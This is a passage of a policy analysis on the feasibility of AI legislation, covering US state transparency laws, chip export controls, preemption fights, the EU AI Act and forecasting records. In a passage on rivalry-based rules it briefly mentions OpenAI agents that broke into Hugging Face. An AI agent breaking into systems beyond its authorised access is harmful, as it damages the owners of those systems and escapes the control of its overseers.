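California's legislature passed an audit requirement in 2024 and abandoned another in 2025, and New York's final law has none. Illinois then adopted one with almost no opposition. Governor Pritzker signed the bill ten days before anyone disclosed the Hugging Face breach, so the breach can't explain why it passed so easily.

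The order in which the states acted is a more likely explanation. By May 2026 the largest developers already had to comply with California's law and were preparing for New York's. Most of Illinois's requirements would therefore add almost nothing to their compliance costs, leaving only the audit requirement to oppose. They had until 2028 to prepare for it or to persuade Congress to override it. Few frontier developers are based in Illinois, so a threat to leave the state would have carried less weight than in California. These explanations are inferences from the timing and the text, and one case can't show how much each factor mattered.

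The estimated chance that a fourth state will pass such a law depends on the reference class. Counting the three laws and the Utah transparency bill that the White House helped kill gives three successes in four. Adding the broad class of all state AI bills, with its 12 percent success rate weighted as ten cases, lowers the estimate to (3 + 1.2) / 14, or 30 percent. That is too high for states in general, because the count omits bills that failed elsewhere with little notice. It may be about right for a state where Democrats hold the governorship and both chambers, as they do in all three states that have passed such a law.

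A fourth state law copying these three would add very little, however. Developers release the same models nationwide, and Davis Wright Tremaine says the three laws already amount to a de facto national standard. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market (Dougherty 2026). An advocate in another state would gain more from a bill that adds a new duty, even if that bill were half as likely to pass.

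### A first step or a substitute

Advocates disagree about whether these laws make stronger ones more likely. Those who favour starting with transparency say that legislators will learn from incident reports which risks are real, and that agencies and auditors will gain the experience that stricter rules require. Anthropic also argued that, without a legal duty, developers of increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety programmes to keep up with rivals.

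Critics reply that a legislature that thinks it has dealt with AI safety will turn to something else, and that companies are writing their own rules. SB 53 gives them some grounds for the second criticism. According to the committee's analysis, the bill sets no particular standards and simply requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A company can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, so promising more increases its legal risk and gives its lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague.

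Companies' existing safety plans suggest what transparency laws leave out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored these plans against detailed criteria. Anthropic's policy got 90 percent for sharing test results with the public, government and its own overseers, but 50 percent for having third parties repeat the tests, because it didn't require this. These scores cover only one company and two criteria, but a transparency law secures disclosure while leaving replication to the developer.

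Events since California passed SB 53 offer some support both for the view that a weak law helps stronger ones pass and for the view that it hinders them. In New York, the law let Hochul replace a tougher bill with a text that another large state had just accepted. Illinois legislators used the same text as a minimum and added an audit requirement. Which effect a weak law has may therefore depend mostly on what the governor of the next state wants.

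The Illinois audit supports the first-step argument less than it seems to. Illinois legislators were already considering annual audits in June 2025, before SB 53 passed, as Bommasani and colleagues noted at the time. The legislators also couldn't have learned much from California's incident reports, because the state's first summary of them wasn't due until 2027. California's law probably made the Illinois bill easier for companies to accept, but it didn't provide the evidence that the argument relies on.

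California's legislature kept passing AI bills after SB 53, and on September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two on AI auditing. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, creates the voluntary scheme, endorsed by OpenAI, for designating independent assessors. McNerney's office says the bill puts one of the expert group's main recommendations into law. But the legislature had weakened the bill, which in an earlier version would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The signed version gives the work to an existing agency.

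These bills are evidence against the claim that transparency laws use up political will. But they don't show that one law leads to a stronger one, because neither bill requires frontier developers to do anything new, and McNerney introduced his before SB 53 passed. The bills would make a later audit mandate easier to carry out, since California would already have a list of auditors. However, a new governor would have to sign the mandate, because Newsom leaves office in January.

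The first official evidence on how SB 53 is working is due from January 1, 2027. The Office of Emergency Services must summarise the incidents reported to it, the attorney general must summarise whistleblower reports, and the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change who the law covers. The individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders will see only totals. If the summary shows no incidents for 2026, the year of the Hugging Face breach, the most likely explanation is that Wiener narrowed the definition too far. If the department recommends wider coverage, the legislature's response will be the first real test of whether evidence from a transparency law leads to a stronger law.

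## Using national security and competition with China

The governors who signed transparency laws could present them as an answer to Trump. But a federal bill needs either Trump's signature or a lot of Republican votes, so its supporters need a reason that appeals to Republicans. People in Washington usually advise them to present the bill as a matter of national security, particularly competition with China.

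The case for presenting a proposal as a matter of national security and competition with China is mostly about procedure. A security bill goes to the armed services, foreign affairs or banking committees instead of Energy and Commerce, and those committees are used to restricting what companies sell abroad. The president may not need a bill, because existing law lets him control exports. Republicans who dislike regulation often make an exception for China, and supporters can try to attach a proposal to the defence bill, which passes every year. Chip exports are the best test of this reasoning because all of these advantages applied.

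### The chip controls since 2022

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security barred exports to China of advanced AI chips and the tools to make them, which it could do without a vote in Congress. Le and colleagues note that chipmakers then lobbied to change the rule's thresholds, allied suppliers revised their plans, and China responded with its own controls.

An agency that can write a rule alone can also change it alone. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip, which is one generation older than its Blackwell chips, to approved Chinese customers. In January the Commerce Department replaced its presumption against licensing such sales with case-by-case review, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI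 Ecosystem* (2026). A day later Trump put a 25 percent tariff on imports of advanced chips meant for customers outside the United States. Exporters must have the chips tested in the United States before shipping them to China, so the tariff is presumably how the government collects the 25 percent share Trump had announced.

Days before the H200 decision, Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, tried to prevent it by introducing the SAFE Chips Act. The Jerusalem Post reported that the bill would have required the department to refuse licences, for 30 months, for any chips better than those China could already buy. *Ricketts, Coons Introduce SAFE Chips Act* (2025), from Ricketts's office, describes the bill as writing the administration's own limits into law. Trump loosened those limits before the bill had advanced.

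The scale of the change became public on November 19, 2026, when Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records. Lau and colleagues report that by May 11 the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped as of May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. Forecasters predicting "chip sales to China" have to specify whether they mean approvals or deliveries, because the 2022 policy had largely given way by the first measure but was still holding in May by the second.

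### One person to persuade

In January 2026, Mast's committee voted 42 to 2 for his AI OVERWATCH Act, which would restrict chip exports, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). The vote did not stop the approvals. Existing law let the president change the policy himself, and his veto power, which normally protects existing law against Congress, then protected the change. Huang had to persuade only the president, while his opponents needed either majorities in both chambers and the president's signature, or two thirds of each chamber to override a veto.

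The defence bill didn't remove this advantage in 2025. The Senate had adopted the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers first claim on advanced chips. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Nvidia, with White House backing, then led the lobbying that got the act removed while negotiators were merging the two chambers' bills. The act's sponsor, the Indiana Republican Jim Banks, says Nvidia spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists. Members don't vote separately on each provision at that stage, so few of them had to defend the removal in public.

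Another China measure survived the same negotiations. According to Mayer Brown's *2026 NDAA Updates To Outbound Investment Rule* (2026), the bill Trump signed on December 18, 2025 put limits on American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology into statute and authorised $150 million to carry them out. The executive branch already had a similar regulation. That probably made the measure easier for the White House to accept than GAIN AI, which would have restricted sales that Trump was about to allow.

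Mast's bill was also weaker than its lopsided committee vote suggested. As approved in January, it would have let Congress block a chip licence by joint resolution, which a president can veto. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) says the bill's notification process copied the one for major arms sales. In 2019 Trump vetoed three resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override him. A flat ban on certain chips would bind a president much more tightly than letting Congress object to each sale.

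### Megaspeed and the 2026 defence bill

*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that by July 2026 senators were preparing to put the AI OVERWATCH Act and two other chip bills into their version of the next defence bill. The White House had not endorsed any of them. Because negotiators had removed GAIN AI from an earlier defence bill, a forecaster in September might reasonably have expected them to remove these bills too.

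On October 29 the New York Times reported that Huang had a close relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, and that US intelligence officials had concluded she was a Chinese asset. Officials were already investigating Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer in Singapore, for chip smuggling. Beijing called the espionage claims unfounded, and Huang told senators he had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. He resigned on November 12, but Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed it to do so.

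Trump's intervention seems to have reduced Nvidia's support in Congress. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on December 3, Huang conceded that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Ricketts told him he had no credibility. *Congress embraces oversight of Nvidia after years of deference to Trump* (2026) reports that Trump defended Huang that day as "the Babe Ruth" of chips, then said Republicans should feel free to investigate him. A Republican senator could now vote against Nvidia without clearly defying the president.

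The same morning, committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to put the three bills into the final defence package. Eastland, citing unnamed people, says Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed. Congress had not published the final text as of December 4, so the table gives only what reporters and sponsors have described.

| Bill | What it would do | Reported position |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; limit remote use of chips in overseas data centres | Cleared for the final text |
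| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips | Cleared for the final text |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to stop selling chipmaking tools to China, then impose US controls on their companies | Cleared, but with a licence requirement for servicing existing tools instead of a ban |
| BLADE Act | Allow sanctions on foreign groups that copy American models without permission | Not among the three reported as cleared |

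If the published text has a 90 percent chance of keeping all three cleared bills, and this defence bill has a 90 percent chance of becoming law, the chance of both is about 80 percent. A veto threat would lower that only a little. Trump vetoed an earlier defence bill in December 2020 over other matters, and Congress overrode him within ten days.

Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* credits the scandal, saying such bills had stalled for more than a year before it. But all three were already in the Senate's bill, and The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that by November 9 the White House had added its own language on overseas data centres to the AI OVERWATCH Act. The scandal probably mattered most in the closed negotiations, where Nvidia and the White House had won the year before.

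The result is also narrower than the headlines suggest. Lau and colleagues describe a revised AI OVERWATCH Act with a permanent ban, but Eastland later reported a ban of at least 18 months. The reported ban covers Blackwell-class chips, which Trump has repeatedly said China shouldn't have, but not the H200, which he agreed to sell. Congress is therefore close to binding the president to a position he already holds. The ban would mainly stop Huang or anyone else from persuading him to allow Blackwell-class sales before the middle of 2028.

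The Chip Security Act shows that an industry can overstate the technical obstacles to a rule. The Semiconductor Industry Association had warned that the required tracking was "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). On November 30 Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas customers to use its software that can report a processor's location. The technical obstacle was evidently smaller than the industry had suggested, though the announcement doesn't prove that the system will catch smugglers.

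### The same argument against regulation

Opponents of AI rules also appeal to competition with China, often more easily than supporters do. When Representative Erin Houchin backed the June draft that would have overridden some state AI laws, she said America should "not regulate ourselves into falling behind China", according to MeriTalk. Trump made a similar case for preemption in December 2025, writing that America needed "only One Rulebook" to stay ahead in AI (quoted in MeriTalk's *NDAA Drops AI Moratorium, TMF Renewal, but Packs Major Cyber Provisions*). Sam Altman also based his case against approval before release on American leadership.

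On the day of Huang's hearing, Trump signed a law that speeds up permits for energy projects and limits who can challenge them in court. Associated Press' *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects* reports that he presented it as a way to compete with China, which he said had opened 11 nuclear plants in four years while America built one. The law also requires new data centres to plan to pay for the extra electricity demand they create. Trump signed the bill less than a month after the Senate voted to advance it, so the China argument can accompany fast legislation when the bill mostly removes obstacles for business.

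Even on chips, both sides claim to be beating China. Huang told senators that leaving the Chinese market would mean conceding "40-50-60% of the world" (Alabama Public Radio's *Alabama Senator Britt takes part in pointed questioning of Jensen Huang* (2026)). In the Townhall article, a former congressman recalls voting for the 1998 defence bill, which subjected commercial satellites to the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. Congress didn't let the president relax those rules until the 2013 defence bill, which shows how long a mistake can last once it is in statute.

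The article adds that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from about 300,000 a year earlier, and attributes such growth to American controls. That may be partly right, but Beijing may also have wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips whatever Washington allowed. In the same period, Chinese companies had permission to buy hundreds of thousands of American chips, and as of May none had arrived.

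Whether appealing to competition with China helps a proposal depends on who bears the burden. A ban on selling chips to China puts much of the burden on Chinese buyers, although Nvidia also loses sales. An audit rule burdens American developers, and a lobbyist can object that Chinese developers don't face it.

### What the framing does to public opinion

Most of the claimed advantages concern Congress, and there is little experimental evidence that the China argument increases public support for AI safety rules. The closest test is a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, which Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe reported in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). They told all respondents that an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read an argument for investing heavily to stay ahead, others read one of two warnings that the race could lead to catastrophic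 war, and a control group read neither.

Respondents then rated their agreement with two policies: investing more in military AI even if that worsened the race, and cooperating with China even at the cost of some American advantages. People who read the plainer of the two warnings agreed significantly more with cooperation than with military investment. Across all groups, the correlation between the two answers was only −0.05, where −1 would mean that support for one perfectly predicted opposition to the other. Many people evidently saw no conflict between competing with China and cooperating with it.

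The experiment doesn't show how support for an audit law would change, since Zhang and Dafoe didn't ask about one, and opinion may have changed in the eight years since. Lundgren and Tallberg didn't test the China argument either, but they found that Americans prefer safety, so a sponsor probably doesn't need the argument to win over the public, though she may need it for the Republican senators and the president.

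### What it costs

Critics worry first about secrecy. The public learned of the approvals for 880,000 chips more than six months after officials granted them, and only because a committee chairman released the records. A safety rule that relies on outsiders to check a company's claims works badly if the government classifies the results or withholds them, as it has done with CAISI's assessments of models.

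A second objection is that rules justified by rivalry tend to target the rival rather than the hazard. None of the four bills would have done anything about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. The BLADE Act is the clearest example because it does concern frontier models. *Senators Kim and Hagerty Lead Colleagues in Introducing Bill* (Office of Senator Andy Kim, 2026) says the act would expose and punish foreign groups that train their own models on the outputs of American ones. The act would protect American developers' property but require nothing of them on safety. Supporters can answer that a larger American lead would give developers room to slow down, but nothing in the bills would require them to do so.

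The MATCH Act also imposes costs on allies. Hindustan Times reports that China provided 19 percent of the revenue of ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, in the first nine months of 2026. Chinese suppliers' share of China's chipmaking tool market has already risen from under a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter, and a ban would encourage these suppliers further. The Netherlands and Japan may also be less willing to adopt common safety rules if an American government later asks them to.

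The United States and China have agreed to talks on AI despite their rivalry, which is some evidence against the last worry, that rivalry makes agreement impossible. The Chinese embassy condemned the chip bills in July. But on September 25, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported. China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned another exchange by November.

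So pending controls didn't prevent talks. But the chip bills had not become law, and the administration had spent most of the year approving chip sales, which may have made Beijing more willing to talk. The two countries also need much less trust to warn each other about an accident than to limit training, because neither side gives up any capability by giving a warning. If the defence bill passes with the MATCH Act in it, China's attendance at the next exchange will be a better test of whether controls prevent talks than the September announcement was.

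### Which rules it helps

The security framing clearly helps export controls, investment limits and sanctions, but a forecaster shouldn't assume that other AI proposals will do as well. The worked example gave a reporting duty a 10 percent chance of becoming law as part of another bill. Three chip measures in this year's defence bill don't justify raising that estimate, because none of them puts safety duties on an American developer.

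The national security argument also strengthens powers that a president can use at his discretion, such as the export law behind June's order to Anthropic. The same argument could help advocates win a stopping power like the one in the FRONTIER Act, particularly if the danger is a cyberattack or a biological weapon. They would then probably face pressure to leave the criteria vague and the decisions secret.

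The framing is at best neutral for audits, published safety plans and prior licences, since opponents can say that each slows American companies down. It is worst for a cap on training, which would probably need China's agreement. The sponsor of an audit bill might still use it to make a narrower argument, for instance that outside auditors should check whether a developer can stop foreign spies from stealing its models. That could win support from a few Republicans on the security committees, but it would justify auditing a company's security more readily than auditing what its models do.

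## Cases in which the judgment proved wrong

A judgment about feasibility can prove wrong only if it was dated and predicted a specific outcome. On June 24, 2025, Senator Ted Cruz said that a ban on state AI laws was in the Republican budget bill and was "going to remain in the bill", according to Axios' *Thune urges "light touch" on AI regulations* (2025). The Senate removed the ban a week later. In July 2026, a Los Angeles Times columnist wrote that if anyone had a shot at passing the FRONTIER Act, it was Jay Obernolte. That remark can't be proved wrong because it is consistent with the Act either passing or failing.

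A single outcome rarely shows that a probability estimate was wrong. An event with a 30 percent chance should happen about three times in ten, so a forecaster who gave it 30 percent hasn't necessarily made a mistake if it happens. But if 35 of the 50 events she rated at 30 percent happen, her estimates were almost certainly too low.

### What forecasters recorded

Few people who make predictions about AI bills publish numerical forecasts, but users of forecasting sites do. The first four forecasts below come from Manifold, where people bet play money, on pages such as *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* The last comes from another site and appears beside Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025).

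| Event | Forecast | Date of forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AI safety law in 2025 | 51% | January 31, 2025 | Yes |
| New York AI safety bill in 2025 | 25% | January 31, 2025 | Yes, if the RAISE Act counts |
| US or California licences for training large models before 2026 | 21% | June 8, 2025 | No |
| Texas HB 1709 becomes law in 2025 | 3% | June 8, 2025 | Disputable |
| Federal bill on AI regulation before 2026 | 5% | September 9, 2025 | No |

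The Texas forecast looks very accurate or very inaccurate depending on which bill counts. HB 1709 died, but its sponsor had replaced it with a narrower bill, HB 149, which the legislature had already passed by June 8 and the governor signed that month. Both bills were titled the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, and the question's wording included both "HB 1709" and the act's initials. The average Brier score for the five forecasts is 0.17 if only the original bill counts and 0.36 if the replacement counts. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50 percent would score 0.25. Five forecasts are too few to judge the site, and only about ten people had traded on the California question by January.

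A forecasting question can also exclude the event that turns out to matter. On May 9, 2026, traders in Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute* put the chance of a new federal safety requirement on AI companies that year, by statute or executive order, at 26 percent. A month later, a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to switch off two models. The question may still resolve no, because that was an agency order under export law.

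Memory is a worse record than these sites because people remember surprises better than outcomes they expected. Suppose an analyst gives each of 100 bills a 5 percent chance of passing and five pass, which makes her perfectly calibrated. If her colleagues remember all five bills that passed but only five of the 95 that failed, she will seem to have been wrong half the time. They may then tell her to be more optimistic, which would make her forecasts worse. The fights over preemption are famous partly because they surprised people, so they can help explain how forecasts go wrong but can't be used to estimate how often.

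### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws into their budget bill. The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. But the bill also covered taxes, spending and much else, and PYMNTS reported that some members who voted for it opposed the ban. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said she hadn't known the ban was in the bill.

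Many insiders expected the Senate's Byrd rule to block the moratorium. The rule lets senators strike a provision from a budget reconciliation bill if its effect on the budget is merely incidental. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on which provisions break it. Weil (2025) argued on May 30, in *The House Reconciliation Bill’s AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule*, that the House text failed the test and that the question wasn't close. He pointed out that in 2021 the parliamentarian had ruled against a minimum wage increase, which would have affected the budget far more directly. Cruz himself said it wasn't clear that the provision would survive, according to IAPP's *Congressional pushback on proposed US state-level AI law moratorium increases*. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* reports that Vice President JD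 Vance and Senator John Cornyn also predicted its removal.

Weil was probably right about the House text, but he did not foresee Cruz's response. He listed three ways Republicans could keep the provision: hope that no senator objected, pressure the parliamentarian, or overrule her. Cruz instead rewrote it as a condition on federal broadband grants, and the parliamentarian cleared the new version on June 21. Jason Van Beek, who had spent two decades as a Senate aide and was lobbying against the moratorium, told Obsolete he was shocked. The parliamentarian later made Cruz narrow the provision to states that took part of $500 million in new money, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #58*.

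After the ruling, Republican leaders became too confident. John Thune, the majority leader, told Axios that he expected "some version of" the moratorium to stay in the bill, but said members' objections might change it. Opponents needed 51 votes to remove it, which meant four Republicans if every Democrat joined them. By June 26, Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul had reportedly signed a letter against it, and Kevin Cramer and Rick Scott had voiced concerns. PYMNTS named two more Republicans, Jim Banks and John Curtis, as undecided. Seventeen Republican governors also opposed it, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*.

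Blackburn then agreed to a five-year version with exemptions, but abandoned the deal after Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and others reportedly contacted her. On July 1, the Senate adopted her amendment to strike the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against it.

The 99 votes overstate the opposition, since Cruz and others voted to remove the provision after they had failed to save it. *Senate Strikes Potential AI Moratorium* suggests that the five-year version could have passed narrowly. This is plausible because, if Blackburn had kept to the deal, opponents would have needed four of the other six doubtful Republicans. Thune was wrong, but a different decision by one senator might have made him right.

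Forecasting questions also defined a moratorium differently. Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025) counted one of any length, including one tied to federal money. The rules of Manifold's *10 year moratorium on any regulation on AI through Budget reconciliation bill?* kept changing, and days before the vote its creator decided that a penalty of $500 million or less per state wouldn't count. If the Senate had passed the version that the parliamentarian cleared, the first question would have resolved yes and the second probably no.

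### The 2026 defence bill

Two days after the vote, Alix Fraser of the advocacy group Issue One called reconciliation "the best possibility for something this bad to get through", according to Axios' *New push for national AI rules likely after state ban fails* (2025). Route Fifty's *AI moratorium could return despite removal from ‘Big, Beautiful Bill’* (2025) cited experts who thought a second attempt was likely and could succeed. A second attempt followed, but it got less far than the first.

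In November 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill with Trump's backing. On November 24, traders in Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* put the chance of a preemption law passing by that date, in any bill, at 38 percent. Only six people had traded, so this is weak evidence of what informed people expected.

Preemption of state AI laws looked unlikely to pass as part of the defence bill. MacKenzie pointed out in *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA* that neither chamber had included preemption in its version of the bill and that Scalise had published no text. The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025) had voted by a supermajority to oppose any such language. Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) reports that several Republican lawmakers and governors also fiercely opposed it. On December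 2, Scalise told reporters that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

The change of bill had made the task harder, because Republicans could pass a reconciliation bill alone but needed Democratic votes in the Senate for the defence bill. The defence bill's backers also had a strong reason to drop an unrelated dispute that might delay it.

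### The executive order

Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* argued that this second loss could hurt the industry more than the first. Nine days after Scalise gave up, Trump tried to override state laws without Congress. His executive order of December 11 ordered a Justice Department task force against state AI laws and told other agencies to consider withholding federal money from states that had them (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Four days later, Butler (2025) wrote in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* that an executive order alone could not block the states.

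So far he has been right. The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026, but by May the Commerce Department's list of burdensome laws and related work at two other agencies had stalled, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. New York and Illinois enacted frontier safety laws after the order. In late November Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the task force would produce a court ruling before Congress wrote a statute.

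Colorado replaced its AI Act while a Justice Department suit was pending, so a forecaster who said the order would have no effect might have been wrong. However, the legislature had already postponed the law in August 2025, before the order existed.

The most specific forecast came from State of AI, an annual report. In the autumn of 2025, it predicted that Trump would issue an order banning state AI legislation and that the Supreme Court would find the order unconstitutional. State of AI's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?* counts the first half as correct, but concedes that the order relies on lawsuits instead of a ban. It also says that the prediction fails if no case reaches the Supreme Court within the year. That year ended in October 2026 without a ruling.

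The forecast combined a fairly likely event with a very unlikely one. If the order had a 60 percent chance, and a Supreme Court ruling against it within a year had a 5 percent chance once Trump signed it, the chance of both was 3 percent. (These numbers are invented, but cases seldom go through three levels of court so quickly.)

### The three-year version

When the White House again asked Congress for preemption in March 2026, AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) called passage "a heavy lift". The Manifold market had fallen to 24 percent by March 24. In May, Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom warned that preemption gets harder as states pass more laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026).

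The draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan published on June 4 was much more limited than the 2025 moratorium. For three years, it would have overridden only state laws on how developers build models, and it would have created federal safety duties in return. Three of its six sponsors were Democrats, so anyone who had concluded from the 99 Senate votes against the moratorium that Democrats wouldn't support preemption was wrong. Broadband Breakfast still gave the draft "daunting odds".

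The House Democrats' AI commission rejected the draft the same day, saying it could not serve as "the basis for productive dialogue", according to Tech Times. By early December there was still no sign of a hearing on the safety bill, and Trahan's rewrite had dropped most of the preemption. On December 1 Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican, was still attacking the three-year freeze, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI", according to Keith.

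Democratic opposition was the visible obstacle to preemption, and the election increased it. But the 24 percent forecast has not yet proved wrong, because the question stays open until January 3 and would resolve as "yes" if a year-end bill included even a narrow preemption clause.

### The European rules for general-purpose models

Many people wrongly expected the EU's proposed duties on foundation models to fail. The European Parliament voted in June 2023 to add them to the AI Act. On November 10, French, German and Italian officials told the other negotiators that they opposed binding rules for such models, and the Parliament's side broke off the meeting. About a week later, the three governments proposed codes of conduct instead, with no sanctions at first. The developers Mistral, in France, and Aleph Alpha, in Germany, had lobbied against the duties.

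Many people following the talks on the EU's AI Act expected negotiators to drop the duties on general-purpose models, or the whole law to fail. Few published a probability, so most of these forecasts can't be scored. On December 8, 2023, negotiators agreed on binding duties. Developers of general-purpose models have to write technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open models. The testing and incident-reporting duties apply only to models that pose systemic risk. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, criticised the deal within days, and Germany withheld its support until late January. On February 2, 2024, the ambassadors of all 27 member states approved the text.

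To block the law, the three governments needed a fourth to join them, and they would have had to reject all of it, including many rules they wanted. The Parliament also had to agree, and its negotiators insisted on binding duties. With European elections due in June, a failed deal could have meant starting again with a new Parliament. The compromise let developers use a code of practice to show that they complied, which was close to what the three governments had proposed. Although the governments' opposition in November was good evidence of what they preferred, it was a poor guide to how they would vote on the whole law.

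### Two correct forecasts of failure or delay

Forecasters in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* estimated the chance that the United States would enact a law before 2026 that substantively regulates AI or authorises such regulation. Their consensus was about 4 percent in May 2025 and 1 percent in mid-December, and Congress passed no such law. The May forecast deserves more credit than the December one, which required little skill with 19 days left. However, the May forecast was close to the base rate of 2.5 percent at which federal AI bills become law, so the forecasters may simply have relied on that rate.

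The second case is the delay to the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses. In April 2025, the European bodies writing the technical standards said their work would run into 2026, although the duties were due to start in August of that year. Anyone who believed them could have predicted a delay more than a year before the EU postponed the duties to December 2027. People who miss deadlines are usually too optimistic about the next one, so their admitting to a delay is strong evidence that it will happen.

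### Sorting the errors

Five errors explain most of the wrong judgments in these cases and in California, where Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after it easily passed both chambers.

| Error | Example | Sign beforehand | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting votes but not the decider | SB 1047 | Newsom's warning of a "chilling effect" | Estimate the final decision separately |
| Reading leaders' support as members' support | Thune and Cruz on the moratorium | A letter from three Republican senators | List by name the members whose votes are needed |
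| Treating silence as consent | The House vote on the budget bill | No separate House vote on the moratorium | Count only members who have taken a position on the provision itself |
| Extrapolating from the last incident | Concluding from the 99 votes that preemption was dead | Cruz's remark in September 2025 that it was "not at all dead" | Compare the text, sponsors and route of the next attempt with those of the last |
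| Ignoring the vehicle | Preemption in the defence bill; the EU's duties on general-purpose models | No preemption in either chamber's bill; objecting governments that wanted the AI Act | Ask what each player loses if the whole bill fails |

The check for silence is the hardest, because a member who hasn't read a provision leaves no record of not having read it. An analyst can ask the member's staff what they think of the provision. If they haven't heard of it, the member's vote for the larger bill isn't evidence of support for the provision, and opponents may be able to change that vote with a few phone calls.

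Forecasters can overrate or underrate a proposal's chances if they ignore the rest of the bill that contains it. They overrated preemption's chances when its sponsors put it in a bill that was easier to pass without it. They underrated the chances of the European duties because they considered the three governments' dislike of the duties but not those governments' interest in the rest of the law.

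These signs look clearer now than they did at the time. Senators write letters against many provisions that survive. To find out how much weight the June 2025 letter deserved, a researcher would have to collect similar letters from earlier budget fights, including those that changed nothing, and count how often the opposed provision failed.

Analysts should also record their reasons, because a correct forecast can rest on a bad argument. In Manifold's *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025?*, one trader bet against the moratorium, arguing that passing it would mean overruling the parliamentarian and effectively ending the filibuster. The trader won the bet, but the argument was wrong, because the parliamentarian cleared the provision and a simple majority could have passed it. Scoring only the outcome would have made that argument look reliable.

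## Whether feasibility is a fixed limit or can be changed

An analyst who in 2023 gave the proposed six-month pause in AI training almost no chance was right. But the campaign for it could still have been worthwhile, because a campaign can fail to win its demand and still improve the odds of a later one. Whether it does depends on which obstacles people can change, how soon, and with how much effort and money.

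### Hard and soft constraints

The philosophers Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith have an influential account of how obstacles that rule a proposal out differ from those people can overcome. In *Political Feasibility*, they define feasibility for particular agents in a particular historical setting and propose two tests.

The first test is whether the proposal breaks a hard constraint, such as a law of logic or physics. *Justice and Feasibility* (Gilabert 2017) gives the example of strikers who demand that every worker in the country earn more than the national average. The second test compares proposals by their chance of success under soft constraints, such as a country's economy, institutions and culture, which make success less likely but not impossible.

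Hardly any AI proposal fails the first test outright. But *Understanding Political Feasibility* (Lawford-Smith 2012) adds hard constraints that hold only for a time, such as the size of the available workforce. Similarly, a licence that depends on a reliable test for loss of control is impossible today because nobody has invented such a test, but it may be possible in 2032.

For the second test, Lawford-Smith defines the feasibility of an outcome *O* as

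*P*(*O* | max *A*)

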